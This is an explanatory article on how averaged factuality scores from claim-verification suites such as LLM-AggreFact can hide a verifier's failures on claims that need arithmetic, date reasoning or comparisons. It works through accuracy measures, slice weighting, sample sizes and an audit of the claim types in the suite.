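# Why overall factuality scores can hide failures with numbers, dates and comparisons

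## What factuality scores measure

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. Researchers measure their factual reliability with test suites, which are collections of thousands of claims that human annotators have labelled. Each system receives a single overall score, and people choosing between systems tend to compare those scores. Most of the claims can be checked by finding the right sentence in a text. A small share require a further step, such as adding up figures, working out how long something lasted or telling which of several quantities is largest. Because that share is small, a system can fail on these claims and still score well.

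### Claim verification

Factuality scores are based on claim verification, the task of deciding whether a given text supports a given claim. Researchers call a model that does this a verifier. It may be a small model built only for this task or a general language model that follows instructions. The verifier receives a document and a claim and returns a verdict of supported or not supported. Ollama, which distributes models that people can run on their own computers, gives the example of a document about students who meet in the school library to revise for their finals. The verifier answers yes to the claim that the students are preparing for an examination and no to the claim that they are on vacation.

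A verifier can be written as a function M(D, c) that takes a document D and a claim c and returns 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it does not. When a claim comes with several documents, *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) counts it as supported if at least one of them supports it, so the (claim-level) result is the largest value of M over the set.

The verdict depends on whether the document supports the claim, not on whether the claim is true. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) states explicitly that a true claim counts as unsupported if it does not follow from the document. By the same rule, a false claim passes if the document contains the same mistake.

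Using only two labels also fails to separate claims that contradict the source from claims that the source merely doesn't support. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news item that values Apple at $900 billion after strong international sales. One claim puts the value below $600 billion, which contradicts the item. Another credits demand for the iPhone X, which the item does not mention. The distinction matters a good deal for claims about numbers, because a verifier that rejects a wrong total gets full credit whether it worked out the right total or merely failed to find the figure in the text.

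Claim verification differs from "closed book" tests, in which a model answers from memory with no document in front of it. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the web page of the large verification suite LLM-AggreFact, places closed-book tests outside its focus and gives FActScore, in which models write short biographies, as an example. Those biographies still have to be checked for accuracy. Tang and colleagues note that a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words breaks down into 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 verifications per biography. No one does that by hand at scale, so closed-book scores also depend on an automated verifier.

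Verifiers have two main uses, grading and training. In Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), which tests whether models keep to the source material in a prompt, other models do the grading. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, point out that developers also use verifiers as reward models, which score a model's text so that training can push the model towards text that scores well. A verifier that cannot tell a correct sum from an incorrect one will let such errors through when it grades and give a model in training no reason to stop making them.

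### LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck

Much of the evidence on verifiers concerns one suite, LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues assembled in 2024 from ten existing datasets of human-labelled claims. With one exception, the claims are sentences or short passages that language models wrote while doing ordinary tasks, such as summarising a meeting or answering a question. Tang and colleagues left out datasets with planted errors, reasoning that these do not look like the errors models really make. That choice is sensible, but it means the mixture of claims depends on what the models happened to write. Nobody set a quota for claims that need arithmetic or a comparison of dates, and few of the claims need either.

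After publication, the maintainers added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. According to *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on detecting unsupported statements, RAGTruth contains summaries, descriptions of structured data and answers to questions, generated by six language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. The table shows what the test portion contains.

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Test claims | Share unsupported |
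|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Whole summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences, checked against the pages they cite | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning towards an answer | 1,710 | 77% |
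| ClaimVerify | Answers from four generative search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts taken out of models' answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts in 32 fields | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| RAGTruth | Summaries, data descriptions and answers | about 16,000 | about 9% |

The figures for the first ten datasets come from Tang and colleagues. RAGTruth's size is the total of 29,300 test claims that *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports for the whole suite, minus the claims in those ten. This late addition therefore supplies more than half of the total. Its share of unsupported claims is a rough estimate, based on the 4 that Do Rosario and Atef found in a sample of 45 from the development portion.

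Papers give different numbers of datasets for the same data. Rao and colleagues report nine, as do Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, while most others report eleven. The original ten datasets hold 12,949 test claims, so a total of 29,300 must include RAGTruth. The counts probably differ because AggreFact and TofuEval each consist of two sets, and some authors count names while others count sets. The results table of Bergeron and colleagues shows both counts, with eleven columns of scores under nine names.

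Neither of the papers that give a total of nine explains it, and the explanation does not fit them perfectly. Rao and Callison-Burch discuss AggreFact-CNN as a separate dataset, and the nine works that Rao and colleagues cite for the suite do not include REVEAL, LFQA or RAGTruth. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reaches nine by listing AggreFact as a separate benchmark and counting the two TofuEval sets individually. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, reach fourteen by splitting RAGTruth into its four parts. The total that matches the published leaderboard is eleven.

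Along with the suite, Tang and colleagues published a family of small verifiers called MiniCheck. They used two procedures to create artificial training data, aiming to match GPT-4, then the strongest verifier in their comparison, at a fraction of the price.

The first procedure starts from a claim that a person wrote. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that together support it, though neither does alone. GPT-4 then combines all the sentences into a document that supports the claim, and writes a second document that leaves out one sentence of a pair. GPT-4 judged that 53% of these second documents still supported the claim, and the researchers discarded them. The rest became examples of documents that do not support the claim. The second procedure starts from real news articles. GPT-4 summarises a section of an article, and the researchers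 then delete the section's sentences one at a time to see which facts in the summary lose their support.

A model trained on such pairs has to check every part of a claim and combine information from several sentences. Neither procedure singles out calculations, dates or rankings.

The best of the original models, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scored 74.7 on the ten datasets, against 75.3 for GPT-4. Running the test cost 24 cents with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4. The company Bespoke Labs later trained a larger version with 7 billion parameters, which scores 77.4 on the eleven datasets. Rao and colleagues, Bergeron and colleagues and Seo and colleagues all test this larger version when they write about MiniCheck. The name MiniCheck-7B distinguishes it from the earlier models.

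### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro F1

The last column of the table shows why the share of correct verdicts is a poor measure for this suite. A verifier that always answered "supported" would be right about 90% of the time on AggreFact-CNN but less than 25% of the time on REVEAL.

A small example shows how the usual measures deal with this. Suppose a verifier judges 100 claims, of which the annotators marked 80 as supported and 20 as unsupported, with these results:

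| | Verdict: supported | Verdict: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| 80 supported claims | 76 true positives (TP) | 4 false negatives (FN) |
| 20 unsupported claims | 12 false positives (FP) | 8 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) = (76 + 8) / 100 = 84%

Balanced accuracy takes the share of supported claims that the verifier got right and the share of unsupported claims that it got right, and averages the two:

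balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] = ½ × [76/80 + 8/20] = ½ × [95% + 40%] = 67.5%

Macro F1 needs two intermediate quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the verifier's verdicts with that label that are right, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that the verifier finds. F1 combines them, and macro F1 is the mean of the two F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

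F1 for "supported": precision 76/88 = 86.4%, recall 76/80 = 95%, F1 = 90.5%

F1 for "not supported": precision 8/12 = 66.7%, recall 8/20 = 40%, F1 = 50%

macro F1 = ½ × [90.5% + 50%] = 70.2%

So the same hundred verdicts score 84% on accuracy, 67.5% on balanced accuracy and 70.2% on macro F1. The verifier misses 12 of the 20 bad claims, but this has little effect on accuracy because there are so few bad claims. A verifier that always answered "supported" would have an accuracy of 80%, a balanced accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of 44.4%.

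Tang and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for LLM-AggreFact, and most later work on the suite follows them. Seo and colleagues use macro F1, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those on the leaderboard. Plain accuracy remains common for test sets with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, where it equals balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of guessing the more common label, but it still combines two error rates into one number. If the verifier above had caught 95% of the unsupported claims and accepted only 40% of the supported ones, its balanced accuracy would again be 67.5%. Godbole and Jia found a similar case on ExpertQA. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck-7B had roughly the reverse pattern and the same balanced accuracy.

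In a recent case of the same kind, Do Rosario and Atef gave 495 claims from the suite to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and to a much cheaper commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability. The two models scored 73.8 and 73.3, a difference well within the margin of error. But GPT-6 Astra let through 14% of the unsupported claims and the cheaper model let through 23%, a difference that matters more to someone who wants a verifier to stop errors.

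The overall score on LLM-AggreFact is the unweighted mean of the balanced accuracies on its eleven datasets, so each dataset counts equally regardless of size. The practical range is narrower than 0 to 100. Guessing gives about 50, and Llama-3.2-1B, a very small general model, scores 50.3 in Bergeron and colleagues' table. Qwen3-32B has the highest score in that table, 77.6, just ahead of MiniCheck-7B.

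GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model than any of these, did no better on its sample of claims. The set-up may be part of the reason, since the model did almost no reasoning before most of its answers, although a higher reasoning setting raised its score by only 0.3 points. The labels are probably another part. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 claims from fourteen datasets, eleven of which make up LLM-AggreFact, and judged 6.7% mislabelled and a further 9.1% ambiguous. A verifier can lose points for judging such claims correctly.

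### Numerical, temporal and comparison reasoning

Three kinds of claim require more than finding the right passage. The first requires numerical reasoning, which means calculating, converting or rounding the numbers in the document to get the number in the claim. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the document gives the boiling point of water as 212F, and the claim says that water boils at 100C. The document supports the claim, since 100 × 9/5 + 32 = 212, but MiniCheck-7B classified it as unsupported. A verifier with only 1 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before answering, classified the claim correctly, although its reasoning also included the false statement that 100C equals 100F. A method that only matches words would reject the true claim because the figure 100 appears nowhere in the document, and it would find a closer match for the false claim that water boils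 at 212C.

The example is not clear-cut, because the conversion formula is not in the document either. Seo and colleagues treat claims that depend on outside knowledge, such as the value of gravitational acceleration, as ambiguous, so a strict annotator could defend MiniCheck's verdict. This ambiguity does not arise when the document contains every number the calculation needs. If a document reports that a theatre sold 40 tickets on Friday and 65 on Saturday, it supports the claim that the theatre sold 105 over the two days, even though the number 105 does not appear in it. Rounding is harder to judge, because whether 1000.3 in a document supports a claim of 1000 depends on how exact the figure needs to be in context.

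Temporal reasoning means ordering dates, computing durations or working out which fact held at which time. Suppose a document reads "Okafor joined the board in June 2014, two years after the merger". The claim "The merger took place in June 2014" is wrong, even though the document mentions both the merger and that date, a few words apart. The correct claim, that the merger took place in 2012, contains a year that does not appear in the document. Similarly, a document that says Brandt was mayor from 2009 to 2015 supports the claim that Brandt was mayor in 2012, but the reader has to recognize that 2012 falls within that period.

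Comparison reasoning means judging which of two or more quantities is larger, or which item ranks first. Suppose a document puts turnout at 61.4% in Northfield and 58.9% in Easton. The claim "Turnout was higher in Easton than in Northfield" is false, and swapping the two names makes it true. Both versions contain the same words, so a method that counts shared words cannot tell them apart. Checking a claim that Northfield had the highest turnout in the county takes more work, because the verifier has to find the figure for every other town, possibly pages away, and make sure that none is missing. The three kinds of reasoning overlap, because calculating a duration is subtraction and putting two dates in order is a comparison.

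Verifiers rely a good deal on word matching, though not exclusively. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their adjacent word pairs that also occur in the document, then tested five verifiers at each level of overlap. Among summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. They were also more likely to reject a supported claim when its wording was very different from the document's. The study did not separate claims about numbers, and claims with high overlap may be difficult for other reasons as well. Still, a sentence copied from the document with one figure changed keeps nearly all of its word pairs, which puts it in the group where these verifiers did worst.

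## How averaging hides a weak category

An overall score is an average, so each kind of claim counts in proportion to how common it is.

### The overall score as a weighted sum

Suppose someone sorts the claims in a test suite into slices, with each claim in exactly one slice. Multiplying the verifier's accuracy on each slice by that slice's share of the claims, and adding up the results, gives the overall accuracy:

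overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here a₁ is the accuracy on the first slice and w₁ is that slice's share of all the claims, and so on up to the last slice, k. The shares add up to 1. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) uses the same sum to describe test suites in general. The weights depend only on how many claims of each kind the suite contains, not on how much an error of each kind matters to a user.

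Take a suite of 1,000 claims, of which 40 need calculation, and two verifiers:

| | 960 other claims | 40 calculation claims | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 80% | 50% | 78.8% |
| Verifier B | 78% | 95% | 78.7% |

A: 0.96 × 80 + 0.04 × 50 = 76.8 + 2.0 = 78.8

B: 0.96 × 78 + 0.04 × 95 = 74.9 + 3.8 = 78.7

A ranks first even though it does no better than chance on claims that need calculation, while B gets nearly all of them right. Those claims make up only 40 of the 1,000 in the suite, so one point of accuracy on the other 960 raises the overall score as much as 24 points on the 40. A leads by 2 points on the 960, so B would need a lead of more than 48 points on the 40 to rank first, and its lead is 45. If the suite had contained 43 calculation claims instead of 40, B would have ranked first. These numbers are invented, but real suites do contain few claims that need calculation.

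Real averages also hide large gaps between topics. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier analysis of MATH, a set of competition problems, in which the overall score was 54% but topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%. They also used patterns of activity inside a language model to measure how often ten common test suites touch on each of tens of thousands of concepts. Most concepts had little coverage, and a few with heavy coverage dominated the averages.

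Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a measure called Harmony, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model performs about equally well across a suite's slices. They computed it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice suites, automatically grouping questions into slices when a model responded to them in similar ways. When they then removed questions that were too similar, scores stayed stable on suites with high Harmony but often changed by a statistically significant amount on suites with low Harmony.

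A low Harmony value is a useful warning, but it does not show which category is weak. In the two-slice example, A and B both have a Harmony of about 0.07, even though A fails at calculation and B excels at it.

### What guessing earns

On a yes-or-no task, a verifier with no skill still gets about half its verdicts right, so having no skill in one category lowers the overall score by only about half that category's share of the claims. If 40 of 1,000 claims involve calculations, a verifier that judged the other 960 perfectly and guessed at random on those 40 would score about 98%.

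The loss is even smaller against a realistic competitor. A verifier that scored 80% on both slices would lead A by only 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 points. If the task were instead to produce the correct total, a system that could not add would score close to zero on the slice, and the gap would be about 3.2 points.

Most verifiers give a verdict on every claim, even those they cannot judge. The models in *MiniCheck*, for example, compute a score for each claim and return "supported" if the score is above 0.5. A score close to 0.5 indicates almost complete uncertainty, but the claim still gets a definite verdict, which gets full credit if it happens to be right.

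A verifier can score 50% without answering at random. Suppose it rejects every claim whose figure does not appear in the document. It will then reject every calculated total, correct or not. If 20 of the 40 calculation claims are correct, it scores 50% without doing any arithmetic. If only 10 are correct, it scores 75% on plain accuracy, so a category with uneven labels can make a verifier that lacks the skill look fairly competent.

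*SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how well language models handle individual characters, includes a task of deciding whether a string is a palindrome. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, was right on 97% of the strings that were not palindromes but only 43% of those that were, because it strongly favoured answering no. Its overall score of 70% hides this gap and looks like moderate ability with some noise. Although the task doesn't involve checking documents, a verifier that rejects unfamiliar numbers would produce the same pattern.

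### Why balanced accuracy and macro-averages do not help

Balanced accuracy corrects for uneven labels, but a rare kind of claim is still rare among the supported claims and among the unsupported ones. Suppose calculation claims make up 4% of the supported claims and 4% of the unsupported ones, and that A's accuracy on each slice is the same for both labels. Its results are then:

share of supported claims judged correctly = 0.96 × 80 + 0.04 × 50 = 78.8

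share of unsupported claims judged correctly = 0.96 × 80 + 0.04 × 50 = 78.8

The mean of the two is again 78.8, and A stays ahead of B.

A macro-average over datasets gives every dataset equal weight, regardless of size. A category's weight in the overall score is then the mean of its shares in each dataset. If 4% of the claims in every dataset need calculation, those claims still have a weight of 4%.

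If the calculation claims are unevenly distributed across the datasets, macro-averaging changes their weight, but only as a side effect of dataset size. WiCE has 358 test claims and RAGTruth about 16,000, yet each dataset supplies one eleventh of the overall score on LLM-AggreFact. Ignoring the adjustment for labels, a calculation claim in WiCE therefore counts about 45 times as much as one in RAGTruth, even if both need the same sum.

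To give each kind of reasoning equal weight, someone would have to label the claims in LLM-AggreFact by kind of reasoning. The plain mean of the two slice scores would then be 65% for A and 86.5% for B, which reverses the ranking. But 40 claims would then determine half of the score.

### A comparison on 495 claims

In October 2026, Do Rosario and Atef of CustomGPT.ai published a comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a much cheaper model. It shows how models with nearly equal scores can make different errors. The comparison used 495 claims, 45 from each of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Annotators had marked 297 of the claims as supported and 198 as unsupported.

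| Measure, in % | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, macro-average over datasets | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Balanced accuracy, pooled | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| Accuracy | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| Macro F1 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Unsupported claims approved | 23.2 | 14.1 |
| Supported claims approved | 81.8 | 73.4 |

On the suite's usual measure, the macro-average, Jev trailed by 0.56 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.6 points behind to 4.5 points ahead, which is too wide to show either that one system is better or that the two are equally good.

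The systems differ much more clearly in how often they approved unsupported claims. Of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev approved 46 and GPT-6 Astra approved 28, a gap of 9.1 percentage points with an interval from 4.6 to 13.6. Jev offset this by also approving more of the supported claims. The gap therefore reflects how readily each system approves claims, and any verifier could approve fewer unsupported claims by rejecting more claims of both kinds.

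Jev scored 79.3 when the claims were pooled and 73.3 when the datasets were macro-averaged. Every dataset supplied 45 claims, so the difference comes from the mix of labels. The sample from AggreFact-CNN had only 7 unsupported claims. Those are 7 of the 198 unsupported claims in the pooled score, but in the macro-average they determine half of one dataset's score. Jev's balanced accuracy on that dataset was 48.7, slightly worse than guessing.

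Much larger differences between the systems on individual datasets cancelled out in the average. GPT-6 Astra led by 20 points on AggreFact-CNN, while Jev led by 14 on ExpertQA. When Do Rosario and Atef ignored which system was ahead, the gaps on the eleven datasets added up to 75.5 points, or almost 7 points per dataset. Subtracting Jev's leads from GPT-6 Astra's leaves 6.1 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour, and dividing by eleven gives the overall gap of 0.56. Some of this cancelling is probably noise, since a score based on 45 claims is imprecise. On RAGTruth, only 4 sampled claims were unsupported, so one changed verdict on those claims would move the dataset's score by 12.5 points and the overall score by 1.1, twice the overall gap between the systems.

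The order of the two systems is unreliable for other reasons too. An earlier run of Jev on the same claims scored 72.4, so the gap between Jev's two runs was larger than the gap between Jev and GPT-6 Astra. A small correction to GPT-6 Astra's instructions had raised its score from 73.1 to 73.8, which moved it ahead of Jev. CustomGPT.ai also sells a product that verifies claims, although it has published all the predictions and code.

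The study divides errors by label and by dataset, but not by kind of reasoning. Both systems had instructions to reject claims with wrong numbers or dates, but the results don't show how often either one did. The gap in approvals therefore doesn't show which system is better at calculation.

### The case for the overall score

The overall score correctly predicts how often the verifier will be right if the user's claims are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those in the test suite. For such a user, A and B are about equally reliable. The prediction fails when the mix of claims is different. For someone checking company accounts, where half of the claims might need calculation, A would be right 65% of the time and B 86.5%.

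*Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that averages are a good way to find a dependable default model for many purposes but a poor way to find the best model for a particular job. The study used 51 datasets for testing models that make predictions from tables of data, and added imaginary models to the rankings. One that ranked sixth on every dataset took first place on average rank. Another, which ranked first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest, missed the top ten on four of the five main measures.

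The main argument for the overall score is statistical, because small slices are noisy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the claims in a suite as a random draw from a much larger population of possible claims. The score then estimates the verifier's accuracy on that population. If the verifier gets a proportion p of n independent claims right, the 95% margin on either side of its score is:

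margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 40 claims at 50%: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.155, or about 15 points

For 1,000 claims at 78.8%: 1.96 × √(0.788 × 0.212 / 1,000) = 0.025, or about 2.5 points

So A's true accuracy on calculation could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The overall score is far more precise, but A and B differ by only about one claim in 1,000, which is too small a gap to justify ranking A above B.

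The formula becomes unreliable for small slices. B got 38 of the 40 calculation claims right, and the formula gives it a range from 88% to 102%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. A verifier with a perfect score would have a margin of zero, but 40 claims can't establish that it never makes mistakes.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results and found them too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They advise against relying on the whole suite's size when judging one part of it, and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian method instead. The Wilson interval always stays between 0 and 100%, and for B it runs from 84% to 99%.

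Both calculations assume that the claims are independent. Claims about the same document often are not, because a verifier that misreads a table may get every claim about it wrong. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error (the quantity that the 1.96 multiplies) three times as large. If all the claims from a report were right or wrong together, 40 calculation claims from ten financial reports would carry no more information than ten independent claims. Problems of this sort often make reported standard errors too small, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found them to be 40 to 60% too small in typical evaluations.

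### How many claims a comparison needs

Comparing two verifiers on a slice takes more claims than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. Researchers plan such comparisons by their power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. They usually aim for 80%. If the two verifiers judge separate samples, the number of claims that each must judge is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

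The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. To tell a verifier with 70% accuracy from one with 80%:

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

If 4% of claims need calculation, a suite needs about 7,250 claims to include 290 that do. With 40 claims per verifier, the chance of detecting the difference is about 18%.

Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a new model that is 2 points better than an old one, compared on 500 test items where the two agree 90% of the time. The comparison has a statistical power of about 25%. When it does find a significant difference, the measured gap is on average 1.9 times the true one, because only an unusually large gap can reach significance. A large gap measured on a slice of 40 claims may be exaggerated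 in the same way.

Large failures are much easier to find. Testing whether a verifier is guessing doesn't require a second verifier, because guessing would score 50% on average when half the claims are supported. On 20 such claims, a score of at least 15 is significantly better than chance, and a verifier with a true accuracy of 80% will reach it about 80% of the time. The 45-point gap between A and B on calculation would also be clear from 40 claims, since A's plausible range ends near 65% and B's begins near 84%. Small slices are therefore enough to detect a complete failure, but not to rank verifiers a few points apart.

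### Testing both verifiers on the same claims

Comparing two verifiers takes fewer claims if both judge the same ones. Some claims are harder than others for every verifier, so if the two judge different samples, one may get an easier one. With a shared sample, a researcher can subtract the results claim by claim, and the claims that both get right or both get wrong cancel out.

What matters then is how often exactly one of the two verifiers is right. In the sample-size formula, this proportion minus the square of the accuracy difference replaces the sum p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂). For verifiers with 70% and 80% accuracy:

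- If their errors are unrelated, exactly one is right on 38% of claims. The term is 0.38 − 0.01 = 0.37, and the test still needs about 290 claims.
- If exactly one is right on 20% of claims, the term is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and about 150 claims are enough.

The second case is closer to what happens in practice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models on a range of tests. On many of these tests, the variance of the difference on shared questions was about the same as the variance of one model's score, which is half of what separate samples would give. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different on separate samples, but by only 8 on shared questions. Averaging several answers from each model to every question lowers the required difference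 to between 2 and 4 points, because models often answer the same question differently between attempts.

The 495-claim comparison fits this pattern. One system was right and the other wrong on 15% of the claims, compared with the 33% expected if their errors were unrelated. But Do Rosario and Atef note that the interval on the difference between the systems' scores, about 10 points wide, was no narrower than the interval on either score alone. They attribute this to the macro-average, which combines eleven small, noisy dataset scores. Testing both systems on the same claims still helped, since two separate samples would have given an interval about 14 points wide.

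However, if one verifier guesses at random, testing both on the same claims is no more precise than using separate samples, because whether a guess is right doesn't depend on how difficult the claim is. If A tosses a coin on each calculation claim, exactly one of A and B will be right on about half of them, however skilled B is. Repeating the test and averaging A's answers would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't help with a verifier that rejects every unfamiliar number, since that verifier gives the same answer each time.

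### The risk of examining many slices

A researcher who looks at enough slices will find one that seems weak. Suppose a verifier is 80% accurate on every kind of claim, and someone divides its results into 20 slices of 40 claims each. The lowest of the 20 scores will on average be about 68%, purely by chance. Comparing two equally good verifiers on 20 separate slices, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm:

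1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. Holm's method, a common way to do this, sorts the results from strongest to weakest. With 13 tests, the strongest must pass a threshold 13 times as strict as usual, the next a threshold 12 times as strict, and so on until one fails. Do Rosario and Atef applied it to their 13 tests. For the gap in approvals of unsupported claims between Jev and GPT-6 Astra, the corrected p-value was 0.005, which stayed well below the usual limit of 0.05. A combined system that passed Jev's uncertain claims to GPT-6 Astra approved more unsupported claims than GPT-6 Astra alone, but the correction raised the p-value for that difference from 0.006 to 0.057, just above the limit.

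A correction works only if it includes every test the researcher ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore applies the correction to all comparisons across models and slices before it returns any results, so that a user cannot correct only for the interesting ones. Slice Finder, the program in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), handles searches where the number of slices isn't known beforehand. It starts with a fixed allowance for false alarms, uses all that remains of it on each test, and adds to it after each discovery. This policy relies on many of the real weaknesses turning up early, and the program tests the largest slices first.

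*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) also cites evidence that slices a program finds by searching for poor performance often contain only some of the examples that belong to a concept, and that the model may do well on the full set. For instance, a program might collect a dozen failed claims about percentages but leave out the many percentage claims that the verifier judged correctly. A definition such as "claims that need calculation" avoids this problem if the researcher settles it before seeing any verdicts and applies it to every claim in the suite. Defining the slices in advance also keeps the number of tests small. With three slices, for calculation, dates and comparisons, Holm's method requires a p-value below about 0.017 for the strongest result, compared with 0.0025 for a search through 20.

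## What the claims in the test suites require

How much an overall score reflects skill at calculation depends on how many of the suite's claims require calculation. Nobody set quotas for such claims in LLM-AggreFact, so the only way to know how many there are is to examine the claims. Rao and Callison-Burch published an audit of this kind in April 2026. They had a language model explain its verdict on each claim, then studied the explanations, which they call reasoning traces, instead of labeling the claims directly.

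### How the audit worked

The audit covered the suite's development portion, about 30,400 claims that researchers use for tuning and keep separate from the test claims. In March 2025, Rao and colleagues gave each claim and its document to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which wrote out its reasoning and then answered yes or no. They also trained a verifier on this written reasoning. They chose GPT-4o-mini over OpenAI's o-series models, which hide their raw reasoning, and DeepSeek R1, whose reasoning was too long.

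The researchers then kept only the traces whose verdict matched the human label, which left about 24,100. They read 100 randomly chosen traces and found them all accurate, which suggests that fewer than about 3% of the traces contain errors.

Annotators then manually read 1,000 traces from all the source datasets and noted the main strategy GPT-4o-mini used to justify each verdict. They merged similar strategies as they went and ended up with six patterns.

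| Pattern | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | Finding a passage that states or contradicts the claim | A sentence about cleaning before a medical examination appears word for word in the document |
| Nuance and implication | Accepting what the document implies | A reviewer's praise for the texture of the shrimp supports a claim about fresh ingredients |
| Absence of evidence | Noticing that the document lacks the information | A text on measuring the temperature of stars never links it to their mass |
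| Synthesis | Combining separate passages | Several bad reviews together support the claim that customers find the food poor |
| Scope mismatch | Noticing that the claim goes further than the document | The document covers conservation of energy, and the claim adds conservation of mass |
| Step-by-step checking | Checking a procedure or sequence | A recipe tells the cook to return the beef to the pan and add tomato sauce |

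### Findings and recommendations

Direct matching is by far the most common pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a high score on the suite mainly shows that a verifier can find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. They also report that scores correlate strongly with the prevalence of direct matching, but they don't quantify the correlation.

Few claims in any dataset require step-by-step checking. RAGTruth has the largest share, at about 0.9%, so these claims make up less than 1% of the suite however the datasets are weighted. If the 29,300 test claims have a similar mix, at most about 260 of them require step-by-step checking. That is slightly fewer than the 290 needed to distinguish a verifier with 70% accuracy from one with 80% when the two are tested on separate samples.

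The other patterns vary widely between datasets. About half of the cases in AggreFact-CNN require synthesis, which makes sense because its claims are whole summaries. According to *MiniCheck*, they average 56 words in the development portion, against 11 in REVEAL. Absence of evidence accounts for less than 1% of cases in AggreFact-CNN and more than 70% in FactCheck-GPT. Much of that gap probably comes from the labels, since 13% of the development claims in AggreFact-CNN are unsupported, compared with 83% in FactCheck-GPT.

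The overall distribution of patterns pools all the claims, so larger datasets count for more, while the suite's score gives each of the eleven datasets equal weight. The ten original datasets have 15,080 development claims between them, so RAGTruth must supply the other half of the 30,400. AggreFact-CNN supplies only 459, or 1.5%. Synthesis therefore matters more to the published scores than the pooled counts suggest. AggreFact-CNN alone adds about 4.5 percentage points to synthesis's share when every dataset counts equally, but less than 1 point when the claims are pooled.

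Rao and Callison-Burch make five recommendations for future suites:

- search for claims that share many words with the document but do not follow from it
- include more claims that need evidence from several sentences
- add a component devoted to numerical reasoning
- report scores by domain instead of a single overall score
- use finer labels, such as "partially supported"

The third would best expose a verifier that cannot calculate. Reporting by domain would help only where one domain contains most of the calculations, as company accounts might. The finer labels already exist for part of the suite. WiCE, REVEAL, FactCheck-GPT, ExpertQA and LFQA originally had a label for partial support, which LLM-AggreFact merges with "unsupported".

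### The claims that the filter removed

The filter discarded 6,300 claims, or 21% of the total, because GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label. Rao and Callison-Burch say that analysing these disagreements was beyond the scope of their paper. Because GPT-4o-mini is a weak model, it may have disagreed most often on the hardest claims, so the filter may have removed the claims the audit was meant to find.

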